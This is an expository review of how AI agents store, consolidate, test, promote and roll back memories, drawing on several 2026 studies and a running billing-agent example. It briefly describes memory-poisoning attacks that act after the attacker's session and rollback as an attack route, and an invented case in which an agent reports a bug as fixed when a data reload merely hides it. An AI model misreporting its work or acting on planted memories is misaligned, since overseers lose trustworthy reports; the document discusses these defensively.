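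Zhang and colleagues attribute the last gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to detail lost when the model first distils a record. They may be right, but the 76.6% comes from records that contain solution code. Records in plain language scored 70.4%, about the same as the best lessons, so the gap may mostly reflect the difference between code and prose. The first step in the table, from 43.2% to 50.0%, is no larger than the default's normal variation between runs.

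Forcing one update for every 32 puzzles, instead of one for each, raised final accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%. A model given more cases at once can sort them better before it generalises. Even with this slower consolidation, the agent performed much worse than one that simply kept its records.

### How lessons go wrong

Some bad lessons come from misgrouping, where the model combines cases that only look alike. One forced update produced a lesson for puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame are kept. The lesson also included a step from a second family of puzzles, finding an object outside the frame with the same shape as one inside, and a step from a third, marking the centre of the inside object with the outside object's colour. No puzzle in the set required this combination. When GPT-5.4 managed its own store, it eventually separated the families and held clean examples of all six,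 but that took 71 updates and 568 puzzles. A model that must write a lesson after every batch has to generalise long before then.

Repeated editing also strips out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a small model rewrote a memory 200 times. An early version included the tip that the agent can cool an object by using the fridge while holding it, without putting it inside. The final version lacked this tip, and 21 of its 38 lessons were instructions to light the target with a desk lamp. The lamp matters only for chores that involve examining something under a light, which made up a sixth of the test. The largest of the three models that used this memory completed 41 of 48 chores with the original version, 22 with the final version, and 19 with no memory.

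Narrow experience causes overfitting. When the model repeatedly received puzzles from one family, its memory still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The lessons had come to describe the particular grids the model had seen rather than the method for solving them.

Failed sessions are particularly risky to distil. In one run the researchers included failed attempts, each paired with its wrong output, expecting the model to discard lessons that had not worked. Instead, the model derived a rule from a fragment that recurred in the failed code, about straightening letter-like shapes by shifting their strokes. No puzzle followed such a rule, yet two of the five lessons at the end of the run were versions of it. A record should include whether the session succeeded, but this model had that information and still treated the failures as examples to follow.

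One bad lesson can outweigh several good ones. One of the eight procedures in a memory for WebShop was to go to the next page of results if nothing suitable appeared, with no rule for when to stop. Deleting it raised GPT-5.4-mini's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181.

### Does optional consolidation help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents should keep raw records and control when they consolidate them into lessons. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second. Auto was about twice as accurate as Force, but Force also discards every raw record, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing when to write lessons from the effect of keeping evidence. With lessons turned off, the agent did at least as well as Auto.

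The study also tested the lessons and records in Auto's memory separately. A solver that read only the lessons did no better than one with no memory, while a solver that read only the records recovered nearly all of the gain. Reading both added a few points over reading the records alone. A separate set of ten-run averages suggests that freedom to choose has little value in itself. Auto beat Force when updates came after every puzzle (49.0% to 43.2%) but lost to it with batches of 8 and of 32. The study therefore shows that forced rewriting does harm, but not that an agent gains by writing lessons selectively.

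It doesn't rule that out either, because Auto is a weak gate. The model decided when to consolidate, and nothing tested a lesson before the agent relied on it. The puzzles also suited raw records unusually well. The records contained correct solutions, and new puzzles came from the same six families, so the store nearly always held a close match. A working agent's log mixes successes with failures, and the next job may not resemble anything in it.

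In the household, shopping and app-based tests, the "raw" records were actually summaries, one per session, and they performed well. Over four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91% with all the session summaries, compared with 75%, 69% and 57% with three published methods that turn sessions into shared lessons, and 52% with no memory. Condensing each session separately seems fairly safe, and most of the damage comes from merging sessions and then editing the result.

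Lesson methods sometimes beat session logs. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with the ACE method, while no arrangement of session logs got it past 70%. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59 with Agent Workflow Memory and 53 with the full log, but it scored 63 with a sample of only 32 records. These are single settings among many, and they are consistent with lessons helping on some tasks and the best method varying.

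### When the records do not fit

Raw records grow without limit. In the padding tests by Zhang and colleagues, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, and 1,200 took up 733,000. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% with the smaller set and 41.2% with the larger, so tripling the number of puzzles brought no benefit. A day's work on billing software would leave much longer logs than a grid puzzle. At some point the agent has to omit or compress evidence.

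Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retain or Consolidate?*, studied where that point lies. They asked a model questions about long conversations and gave it the passages that contained the answer, either as raw text or in condensed form, within a fixed budget of tokens. One condensed form, which they call Abstract, is a higher-level note written across several passages. Another, Merge, combines the facts from several passages into one compact record. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past chats, the results were:

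| Budget in tokens | Questions whose raw evidence fits completely | Correct with raw text | Correct with Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1% | 4% | 52% |
| 64 | 9% | 25% | 59% |
| 128 | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| 256 | 85% | 75% | 67% |

The advantage at 32 tokens is far too large to be chance. At 256 tokens, Merge did clearly worse than raw text, but Abstract's deficit is less certain and might be zero. The same crossover appeared with a second answering model. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter passages, condensing stopped helping at only 64 tokens, so the budget matters relative to the length of the evidence.

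Kang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the value of a condensed note into two parts:

gain = *x* × *n* + *y* × (*n* − *r*)

Here *x* is the share of questions that the note can help with but the raw text cannot, because the relevant passage did not fit. The share of questions where the note displaces a passage that did fit is *y*. The fidelity of the note is *n* and that of the raw passage is *r*, on a scale where misleading evidence counts as negative. (In their full version, *n* may differ between the two groups of questions.)

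Suppose notes have a fidelity of 0.7, raw passages have a fidelity of 0.9, and the note bears on every question. If the budget holds the right passage for one question in ten, the gain from condensing is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.61. If it holds the right passage for nine in ten, the gain is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.2, or −0.11. Condensing and keeping the raw text break even when the raw text within the budget covers about 78% of the questions.

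At 128 tokens, Abstract gained 34 points on questions where some evidence had to be left out and lost 4 where all of it fitted. Merge gained 32 and lost 15. At the loosest budget, the losses were mainly on questions about dates and about facts that had changed during the conversation. Merge lost 23 points on the questions about changed facts. A compact note can easily omit the date or correction needed to answer these questions. Merge gained 18 points on questions that drew on several sessions, but there were only 13 of them.

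These experiments give condensing an advantage because the model wrote each note after the question had arrived, from passages already known to contain the answer. An agent condensing its log at the end of a session lacks this advantage because it doesn't know what later sessions will require. The results also changed when Kang and colleagues replaced the hand-picked passages with ones found by an ordinary keyword search over the whole history. Merge still led at 256 tokens, by 52% to 48%, perhaps because search results contain more irrelevant text to remove.

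A budget of 256 tokens is about 200 words, while current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. The size of the budget relative to the relevant evidence still matters for these models, and that evidence can be small even when the whole log is huge. One old session may be enough to explain a failing invoice test, and the agent can read it directly. A question such as "which tests tend to fail after a database upgrade?" might depend on two hundred sessions, in which case a condensed note is likely to work better.

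### Searching the log

If a task needs only a few old records, the agent has to find them. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes GrepMem, a system that appends everything that happens to a plain text file and lets the agent search it for patterns of characters. GrepMem has no index and no second model to extract facts. On ContextBench, it scored between 95% and 97%, while methods that discard detail scored at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, it beat a summarising method by 8.8 points. GrepMem also keeps a running summary in the context, so the log supplements compression. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to use each method, and an untrained model might search less well.

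Other comparisons also favor plain retrieval. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Luo, 2026) tested plain search over raw conversations against more elaborate memory systems. Plain search came first in six of seven settings, though its lead over the best rival ranged from only 0.13 to 5.53 points. The answering model did worse with a transformed memory than with the raw evidence even when it could read the whole memory, so better search would not have closed the gap. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models, and 90 of the 99 results fell below plain retrieval. It also offers a useful measure for choosing a system, a memory's net value, which is the number of questions only the built memory gets right minus the number only plain retrieval gets right. Both numbers were often substantial, and the same design choice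 could help on one question and hurt on another.

The strongest version of the claim comes from Hatchery, a company that sells tools for agents. It let an agent run database queries and searches over its own event log. Kumar (2026) reports in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the company's blog, that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks and worked better with more capable models. Kumar also reports that with strong models, offline review of past sessions, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls "dreaming", added nothing to what the logs already provided. Hatchery has a commercial interest in this result, but the academic results agree with it in direction.

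Most of these tests ask the agent to recall something, which favours the store with the most detail. But an agent also has to apply lessons that the task doesn't mention. If a user told the billing agent in March to ask before changing any tax rate, a search in June for "invoice rounding error" may never find that conversation. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang) tests whether agents can apply remembered rules and patterns in such cases, and no design won on every kind of task. A simple memory that had matched the best systems on recall lost to systems that extract separate facts when the agent had to apply a rule. It often retrieved the rule, but the answering model failed to act on it. Presenting the rule more prominently closed most of the gap. The simple memory won when the agent had to learn a pattern from examples, because extracting facts had destroyed the form of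 the examples.

Searching logs may also add little when the work itself leaves a record. If Monday's agent leaves a comment in the reloading script about the age of the data, Friday's agent can find it without any log. *Agentics* (theahura, 2026), an essay by a software developer, reports no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their old transcripts, as long as they had other sources of context. The finding was unwelcome, because the writer's company had built a product on the opposite assumption. The essay also reports little benefit from automatically mining transcripts for lessons unless a person took part.

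Keeping a complete log can also do harm. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent with a simple append-only memory scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by one with no memory. An old log entry remains an accurate record of the day it was written, but an agent can easily read it as a description of the present.

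### Keeping each lesson tied to its records

An agent that can always rebuild its lessons can use them without depending on them. Kumar proposes an unalterable event log from which summaries and other views are derived, so a bad summary can be corrected without losing evidence. In one run of the household experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which had no such log, a single update merged 50 lessons, about 48,500 characters in all, into one lesson of 1,960 characters. The number of chores completed by the largest test model fell from 37 to 24. The system had no instruction to prevent the merger, and by the next round its working memory held no copy of the lost material.

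As a simple safeguard in the puzzle experiments, each new lesson had to list the puzzles and earlier lessons it came from, and the researchers saved a copy of the memory at every step. This let them trace a lesson back through its edits. One lesson began with exact instructions for mirroring an object. A later version dropped these and added a step for recolouring, and the final version replaced the recolouring with a shift in position. Each version reads sensibly by itself, and only the saved history shows that the agent had at some point known how to do all three.

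Any measure of confidence needs the same link. A method called ExpeL lets the model vote for lessons that prove useful. After 200 rounds, its top lesson had 99 votes. It told the agent to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, advice that almost no agent needs. Most of the votes had been cast for two earlier, more specific lessons, because the system had replaced the text twice and kept the count.

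For the billing agent, an entry built on these lines might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Lesson | If the invoice test fails and the test data is more than a week old, reload the data |
| Drawn from | Monday's session, in which the test passed after the reload |
| Counter-evidence | Friday's session, in which the data was old but the cause was a rounding error |
| Replaces | Nothing |
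| Written | Monday, after one case |

If the agent later changes the lesson, it writes a new entry that lists this one under "Replaces", and the old text stays in the log. A reader can see that the condition about a week is based on one case, and can open Monday's record to find out how old the data was.

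## Promoting lessons in stages, with tests and a way back

A lesson that links to its evidence can still be false. The billing agent's advice to reload week-old data rests on one success, and a rounding error has already produced a counterexample. Before the agent relies on that advice, its developers have to decide how much evidence is enough, which sessions may read the lesson, and how to withdraw it if it does harm. Staged promotion settles these matters one at a time. The lesson moves through stores that have a growing influence on the agent, with a gate at each step:

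| Step | Sessions that can read the lesson | What lets it move on |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session | None, because no lesson exists yet | The session ends |
| Propose a lesson | None | It links to its evidence and agrees with the log |
| Quarantine | None | It recurs, comes from a reliable source, or satisfies a reviewer |
| Test | Test runs only | The agent does better with it, on replayed and fresh tasks |
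| Limited use | Some of the sessions it applies to | The benefit holds up in real work |
| Default loading | All | Nothing, since this is the last store |
| Rollback | Those that could read it before the change | A revised version starts again in quarantine |

The lesson about invoice data fails this procedure once, passes it in a revised form, and later needs a rollback.

### Logging the session and proposing a lesson

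The first step is an ordinary log with two additions. The harness saves the state of the code and the test database at the start of each session, because nobody can rerun the task later without them. It also records which version of each lesson the agent had in its context. Otherwise, developers who later find a bad lesson cannot tell which sessions it affected.

An agent can propose lessons while it works or afterwards. While it works, it has to guess what will matter later. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's study, links proposing lessons afterwards to sleep-time compute, an idea from researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. With this approach, the model uses the idle time between interactions to organise material it already has, so it has less thinking to do while a user waits. A review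 after the session can also take into account how it ended and compare it with other sessions. But the review uses computing time even if no later task needs the result. According to Kumar, Claude, Codex and Letta's agents do both, making small edits during a session and leaving deeper clean-up to a background process.

In May 2026, Anthropic announced a background process called dreaming for Managed Agents, its service for developers who build agents (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Separate agents read the transcripts of past sessions, look for patterns and propose changes to the memory, according to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026). 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026) lists five jobs for dreaming: correcting notes, linking them into a wiki, moving valuable ones to where every session loads them,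 organising them around a goal, and filling gaps that earlier sessions left.

Proposals vary a great deal in quality. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's experiments, describes a task in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, it learns the correct answer and can write a note for the next session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to go all the way from recording a mistake to forming a hypothesis about its cause, testing the hypothesis, and saving a rule along with how it had confirmed the rule. 박 reports that memory of this kind raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

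On Monday night, the billing agent's review proposes the line "If the invoice test fails and the test data is more than a week old, reload the data". It links the line to Monday's record and adds that nobody has checked the one-week limit.

### Comparing the proposal with the log

The easiest check is to compare a note with the record of what happened. Anthropic gives an example from the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east, and a one-way ledge can drop them back onto the earlier path. Claude used a building near the mountain as its landmark, but wrote down that the building was on the east side when it was on the west, and concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. With that note in its memory, Claude fell back onto the earlier path three times, retreated to a previous town, and never reached the next city.

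Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same memory folder. Claude compared its notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. 机器之心 reports that Claude then used the corrected note to walk straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached the city.

This is one case, and it compares corrected notes with uncorrected ones. An agent that kept only its logs would never have had the false note, so the example doesn't conflict with Kumar's finding that dreaming adds nothing to searchable logs when the model is strong. The example also supports keeping the logs, because without them Claude would have had nothing to check the note against.

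The invoice lesson passes this check because Monday's log records old data, a reload and a passing test. But the check can only rule out false accounts of the past, so reloading the data may still be the wrong response next time.

### Quarantine and the evidence for leaving it

Developers and review processes can read a quarantined lesson, but working sessions cannot. Permissions can enforce this. According to notes A2X published from a workshop on Claude's memory stores, a session can have read-only access to a store. Working sessions could then read the approved lessons without changing them, and send their proposals to a separate store.

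Quarantine limits the harm a false lesson can do and keeps later evidence independent of the lesson. When the invoice test fails again on Friday, the agent hasn't seen Monday's advice to reload the data. It searches the code, finds the rounding error, and records evidence against the lesson. If it had read the advice, it might have reloaded the data and stopped looking.

The simplest test for releasing a lesson from quarantine is whether a second session supports it. This takes little effort and filters out many lessons that arose by chance. Suppose 30% of proposed lessons are false, and in the next relevant session the agent independently reaches a true lesson again half the time and a false one a tenth of the time. Only about 8% of the lessons that recur in that session are then false. But if the agent can read the lesson, it may repeat a false diagnosis as often as a true one, leaving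 30% of the recurring lessons false. Developers should therefore count only sessions that did not have the lesson in context. Requiring recurrence also holds back lessons about rare and serious events, such as deleting a customer's records, which an agent should learn from the first time.

A gate based on source reliability can act after one event. It might rank test output highest, then a developer's statement, then the agent's own guess, then text from a web page. This helps against planted lessons. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can write a poisoned memory during an ordinary interaction that takes effect long after the attacker's session ends. But reliable people also give bad lessons, as when a developer under deadline tells the agent to switch off a failing test. And if a later update merges a planted note with notes from good sources, the merged text may lose the labels showing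 where each part came from.

Human review can catch problems that the other gates cannot detect, such as a lesson that works well but breaks company policy. It mostly fails when there are too many proposals. Twenty a day at five minutes each take an hour and forty minutes, and a reviewer in a hurry will approve whatever sounds reasonable, as the reload advice does. Reviewers' time is probably best spent on lessons about permissions, payments, deletions and disabled checks. Reviewers also need to see each change next to its evidence. The A2X notes describe a helpful arrangement in which dreaming writes a new store for review and leaves the existing one unchanged.

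The invoice lesson has only one success and one counterexample, so it would fail a recurrence gate. If a developer then confirmed that the test data goes out of date after about a week, part of the lesson would have a reliable source, which would be enough to justify a test.

### Testing with and without the lesson

A lesson can be true, well sourced and approved, and still fail to change the agent's behaviour. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a Claude agent that saved a note after each failure while the same bug came back five times. A gate based on measured benefit would have exposed this by comparing the agent's results with and without the lesson.

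For the invoice lesson, the harness restores the saved code and data from Monday and from Friday and runs each task ten times each way. Success on Monday's task proves little, since the lesson came from it. Engineers therefore add a fresh task in which the data is recent and the tax code is faulty. Some invented results:

| Task | Correct without the lesson | Correct with it | Minutes without | Minutes with |
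|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: old data, sound code | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40 | 3 |
| Friday: old data, rounding error | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Fresh: recent data, faulty tax code | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 25 | 25 |

The lesson saves an average of 18 minutes per task across the three tasks, so a gate that measured only time would let it through. But in half of the runs of Friday's task with the lesson, the agent reloads the data, and the new data happens to contain no invoice that triggers the rounding error. The test passes, and the agent reports the problem as solved although the bug is still in the software.

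The developers reject the lesson but keep its text and the reason for rejecting it, so that the next nightly review does not propose it again. They put a revised version into quarantine: "If the invoice test fails, check whether the invoicing code has changed since the test last passed. If it has not, and the test data is more than a week old, reload the data." In a new round of tests, the agent with this version solves Monday's task in 6 minutes and gets Friday's right 9 times out of 10.

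Ten runs are enough to expose a lesson that does this much damage, but not to confirm a modest benefit. If the agent solves 60% of tasks without a lesson and 80% with it, a conventional statistical test needs about 80 runs with the lesson and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few lessons are worth that many runs. A developer can reduce the number by testing related lessons together, but then the benefits of several good lessons can mask the harm from a bad one.

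The test tasks can also be too narrow. Replaying past tasks favours lessons that fit the past, and engineers plant only the faults they think of. A score for finished tasks doesn't measure changes in what the agent refuses or reports, so those changes need separate tests.

### From limited use to every session

The revised lesson next goes to a random half of the sessions in which the invoice test fails. The choice is random because an agent that chose when to use the lesson might choose the easy cases. The developers decide in advance how long the trial runs and what would stop it, such as the agent reporting even one real bug as solved. Suppose that after 30 sessions, the agent takes 35 minutes on average without the lesson and 8 with it, and has not misreported a bug in either group.

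This trial would be too slow for many teams. If the test fails twice a month, collecting 30 sessions takes over a year. Developers can accept weaker evidence or leave the lesson in limited use indefinitely. The second choice often has little downside, because a lesson can be available wherever it applies without being loaded in every session. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation recommends moving instructions that matter only for certain tasks from the file that loads every session into a skill or a rule tied to particular files.

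With default loading, the agent does not have to search for the lesson or know that it exists. This suits a rule such as "ask before changing any tax rate", which the agent may need when nothing in the task would prompt a search. But a false note now reaches every session. Space is also limited. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines, and Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it writes for itself. The invoice lesson doesn't deserve much of that space, so it gets one line in the default file, "Invoice test failures: see the invoice notes", and the full text stays in a separate file.

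An index of this kind can grow into a wiki, a set of linked pages on different topics. Anthropic built one by dreaming over the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had acquired, with about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and compared statements with the originals. Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions and graded the answers against a list of criteria. 机器之心 gives these results:

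| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| The finished wiki only | 48% |
| Search over the original files only | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

With so few questions, a few answers could account for much of the eight-point gap between the last two rows. The gap has some further support, because search with an early version of the wiki met only 54% of the criteria, and the score rose as dreaming continued. Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question when it had both search and the wiki. The wiki alone did worse than plain search, so it was a useful guide to the evidence but a poor replacement for it.

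The wiki's benefit varied with the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which drew on several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help on another legal task, where a single document usually held the answer. In a third case, Claude wrote 68 wiki pages about 10 documents, and the wiki was 1.77 times as long as its sources.

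In one failure, several agents filled in a shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's work. A legal brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude reflect on the failure and revise its own instructions. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, which avoids the damage from constant rewriting.

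### Rolling back

Suppose two months later a clean-up shortens the line in the default file to "Invoice or tax test fails: reload the data". In three sessions the agent reloads the database before looking at a failing tax test, each time erasing test cases that a colleague typed in by hand.

The developers first restore the earlier line. This is easy if the store keeps old versions, as Claude's memory stores do. According to the A2X notes, every edit creates a new version. Restoring the single line is better than returning the whole store to an earlier date, which would also remove every good lesson the agent has learned since.

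But restoring the line does not repair the rest of the damage. The developers search the logs for sessions that loaded the bad version and find the three that erased data. One of these sessions also produced a lesson, "tax tests are unreliable after a reload". The developers have to return that lesson to quarantine and restore the colleague's test cases from a backup. If the agent had sent a customer a wrong invoice, restoring an earlier version could not undo that. Ding and colleagues therefore define recoverability to cover an item, the state derived from it, and the decisions it affected.

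Few systems offer anything like this. In their survey of 435 works on always-on agents, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability. They found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving what an agent stores than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or discarding it. They also list rollback as a new target for attack. An attacker who can trigger a restore might, for example, bring back a poisoned note that had been removed. Permission to restore therefore needs to be protected as carefully as permission to promote lessons.

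A small wording change that skipped the gates caused the trouble. A clean-up should count as a new proposal if it changes when a lesson applies or what the agent should do.

### Fixed rules or the model's own judgement

A procedure like this is a set of fixed rules, which Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt. In *Pokémon Red*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything it encountered. After about 10,000 steps it had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. At a similar stage, Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one top-level file with its current goals, and had won four badges. It saved only what it would not see again in the game, such as plans and strategies.

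Fable 5 is a stronger model in every respect, so the comparison can't show how much of its progress came from better notes. The experiments that varied the instructions are more informative because they hold the model fixed. In the database task, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 did well when Anthropic simply told them that a memory folder was available, but they lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction. It read its own notes in fewer than half of its attempts, and its score almost doubled when Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its hypotheses explicitly.

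The failures-only rule could do harm because it forbids notes about confirmed answers and methods that worked, which are probably the most useful notes when later questions resemble earlier ones. Anthropic now gives its strongest models brief guidance and lets them decide the details. Developers who wrote strict instructions for an older model should probably test whether a newer one does better without those instructions.

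This is good evidence against rules about what an agent may write down, but much weaker evidence against tests that decide which notes it may rely on. In the database task, Claude received the correct answer after every question, so its judgement had constant feedback that a billing agent would rarely get. In the Mt. Moon example, Claude wrote the false note on its own judgement and then trusted it. When Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own puzzle memories, those agents also improved at first and later got worse.

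Even a careful model can save a lesson based on luck. Fable 5 failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, with seven balls. It then changed the timing of its button presses and caught the Magikarp on the next throw, so it saved a rule to change the timing whenever three balls fail. One success after seven failures could easily be luck, and a few dozen throws with each timing would show whether the rule is true.

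A sensible design lets the model write anything into quarantine but bases promotion on results the model does not control. Nothing in the failures-only result suggests that this would do much harm, since the agent still chooses what to record.

### Designs that score lessons and designs that test them

Several published systems promote memories in stages. *The Architecture of Forgetting* explains, for example, that the agent OpenClaw uses a process called dreaming to move items from the working context to daily notes and then to long-term memory. A system can have stages without testing what it promotes, and two designs that are described in detail promote items by salience, meaning how relevant or striking they seem.

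Mody, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CraniMem*, describe a system that first discards any message too dissimilar from the agent's current goal. A language model rates the remaining messages from 0 to 1 for importance, surprise and emotion, and the average of the three is the message's utility. The message then waits in a buffer that holds a fixed number of recent turns. At intervals, or when the agent is idle, the system calculates:

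replay score = utility × (1 + *α* × frequency bonus)

The bonus grows when the same names or concepts recur and when the agent consults the item repeatedly, and *α* sets the bonus's weight. Items above a threshold enter a permanent network of linked facts.

Suppose the false diagnosis "stale data causes the invoice failures" and the true one "the rounding function is wrong" both have a utility of 0.6. The false one has a bonus of 1 because the agent has repeated it often, while the true one is new and has no bonus. With *α* at 0.5, the false diagnosis scores 0.9 and the true one 0.6, so only the false one would pass a promotion threshold of 0.7.

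CraniMem does resist distraction. On 100 questions that require several facts, adding irrelevant snippets lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.323 to 0.312, while the score of Mem0, another memory system, fell from 0.234 to 0.198. With the snippets, CraniMem took about 112 seconds a turn, compared with 10 for Mem0. Mody and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. Because the snippets were unrelated to the goal, the experiment did not test CraniMem against relevant but false statements, which are what a gate for lessons most needs to stop.

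A pipeline from Microsoft has more stages. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, score new events every six hours, promote the top 20%, keep the middle 60% for the time being and remove the rest. Their quarantine lasts 15 minutes and holds only events with anomalies such as duplicates or a wrong time order. After promotion, a summary starts out "silent" and gains strength *A* over *t* hours:

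*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 168)/48))

A summary's strength starts at about 0.03 and takes 168 hours (one week) to reach 0.5, the level at which searches can return it. The original record stays searchable in the meantime, so the agent loses little by waiting. But the formula depends only on time, so a false summary gains strength as fast as a true one. The week would be more useful if the system spent it looking for counterexamples.

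On questions about 475 chat sessions, with room for 200,000 tokens of context, the pipeline scored 70.1% and plain retrieval of the raw conversations scored 71.2%. The difference is well within chance, so this kind of selection had no measurable effect. The result has little bearing on gates for lessons. The full design gives some weight to whether an event led to a completed goal, which is the closest it comes to measuring benefit. Kerestecioglu and colleagues left that factor out because the chat benchmark has no such information, and message length and position in the conversation together made up more than two thirds of the selection score. They also note that the benchmark could not test the silent period.

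The pipeline did better at predicting which events people would return to. On 13,127 issues from the software project VSCode, it scored 97.2% on a measure of whether the events it kept mattered to later activity, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything. It also shrank the store by 58%. This result is useful for saving space, but it isn't evidence that the stored statements were true, because people also return to mistakes.

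Three other designs include tests, but none measures whether the agent performs better with a lesson than without it. Dreaming compares notes with transcripts to check that they match what happened. Opus 5 went further in the database task by testing its hypotheses before it saved them as rules. In the study by Singh and colleagues, executable checks on game-playing agents test whether a tool runs. Ding and colleagues call validation the missing gate in the life of an agent's stored state.

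A system could also use the results of later tasks to learn how to consolidate its memory. *Consolidator* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) describes Auto-Dreamer, by Ye and colleagues, as rewriting an agent's text memory from its stored entries and session records. Reinforcement learning suits such a rewriter because training can reward it whenever the agent does better with the rewritten memory. Unlike a salience score, this reward measures benefit directly, but it measures the average benefit of many rewrites during training. A rewriter that is right 95 times in 100 earns a high reward and still produces five bad memories. Finding them requires testing each rewrite on the agent's own tasks.

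## Deciding when new evidence should replace an old memory

A memory can pass every gate and still become false later because the world changes. Suppose the billing agent has stored two facts: the finance manager wants failure reports by email, and the sales tax rate is 19%. In June the manager writes, "Send the reports to the team chat from now on." The same week, a salesperson writes in that chat, "I heard the tax rate is going up to 21%." The agent should change where it sends the reports but keep the stored tax rate.

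The agent can make two opposite errors here. It rejects a valid update if it keeps sending emails, and it accepts a bad one if it starts charging 21% tax. Always believing the newest statement would prevent the first error but cause the second, and always keeping what is already established would do the reverse.

An agent that cannot tell good evidence from bad can reject more bad updates only by also rejecting more valid ones. If it accepts 70% of new statements regardless of quality, it accepts 70% of the valid updates and rejects 30% of the bad ones. If it accepts more statements, the first figure rises and the second falls by the same amount, so the two always add up to 100%. An agent that can judge the evidence can accept most valid updates and still reject most bad ones.

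### A test of updating and keeping

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measure both errors with a test called MemProbe. They borrow four designs from research on human memory:

- Interference: two answers to the same cue compete, as in the word-pair lists that McCloskey and Cohen used. In the agent version, an established fact competes with a real update and with a later distractor that resembles it.
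- Misinformation: misleading details that people hear after an event can distort their memory of it, especially if the source seems trustworthy. The agent receives conflicting values from users, tools, outdated records and third parties.
- Consolidation strength: well-practised memories resist disruption. The agent should need stronger evidence to give up a fact it has confirmed many times than one it heard once.
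- Reconsolidation: recalling an old memory can briefly make it easier to change. The agent gets a reminder of the old fact before new evidence arrives, and the reminder should not make it accept weak evidence.

Each design has 14 episodes, for a total of 56, and an episode runs over about 22 sessions. In half of the test the agent should update its memory, and in the other half it should keep what it has. Each episode ends with four questions. Some ask for the current value, and others ask for the previous value, whether anything changed, who supplied the information, or the order of events. The scores are:

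plasticity *P* = share of questions answered correctly where the agent should update

stability *S* = share of questions answered correctly where the agent should keep its memory

balance = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

The balance is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which lies closer to the lower one than an ordinary average does. For Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, it is 2 × 28.6 × 54.5 / (28.6 + 54.5) = 37.5, about four points below the ordinary average. The six memory systems scored as follows, in percent:

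| System | Plasticity | Stability | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 37.5 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 | 88.3 |

The plasticity and stability scores mostly rise together. A trade-off appears only between the best two systems, with A-MEM scoring higher on plasticity and Cognee on stability, and it may not be real. Each half of the test has 112 questions. A-MEM answered 18 more correctly than Cognee in the update half and three fewer in the other half, and a difference of three could easily be chance. These results therefore give little evidence that an agent has to resist good updates in order to resist bad ones.

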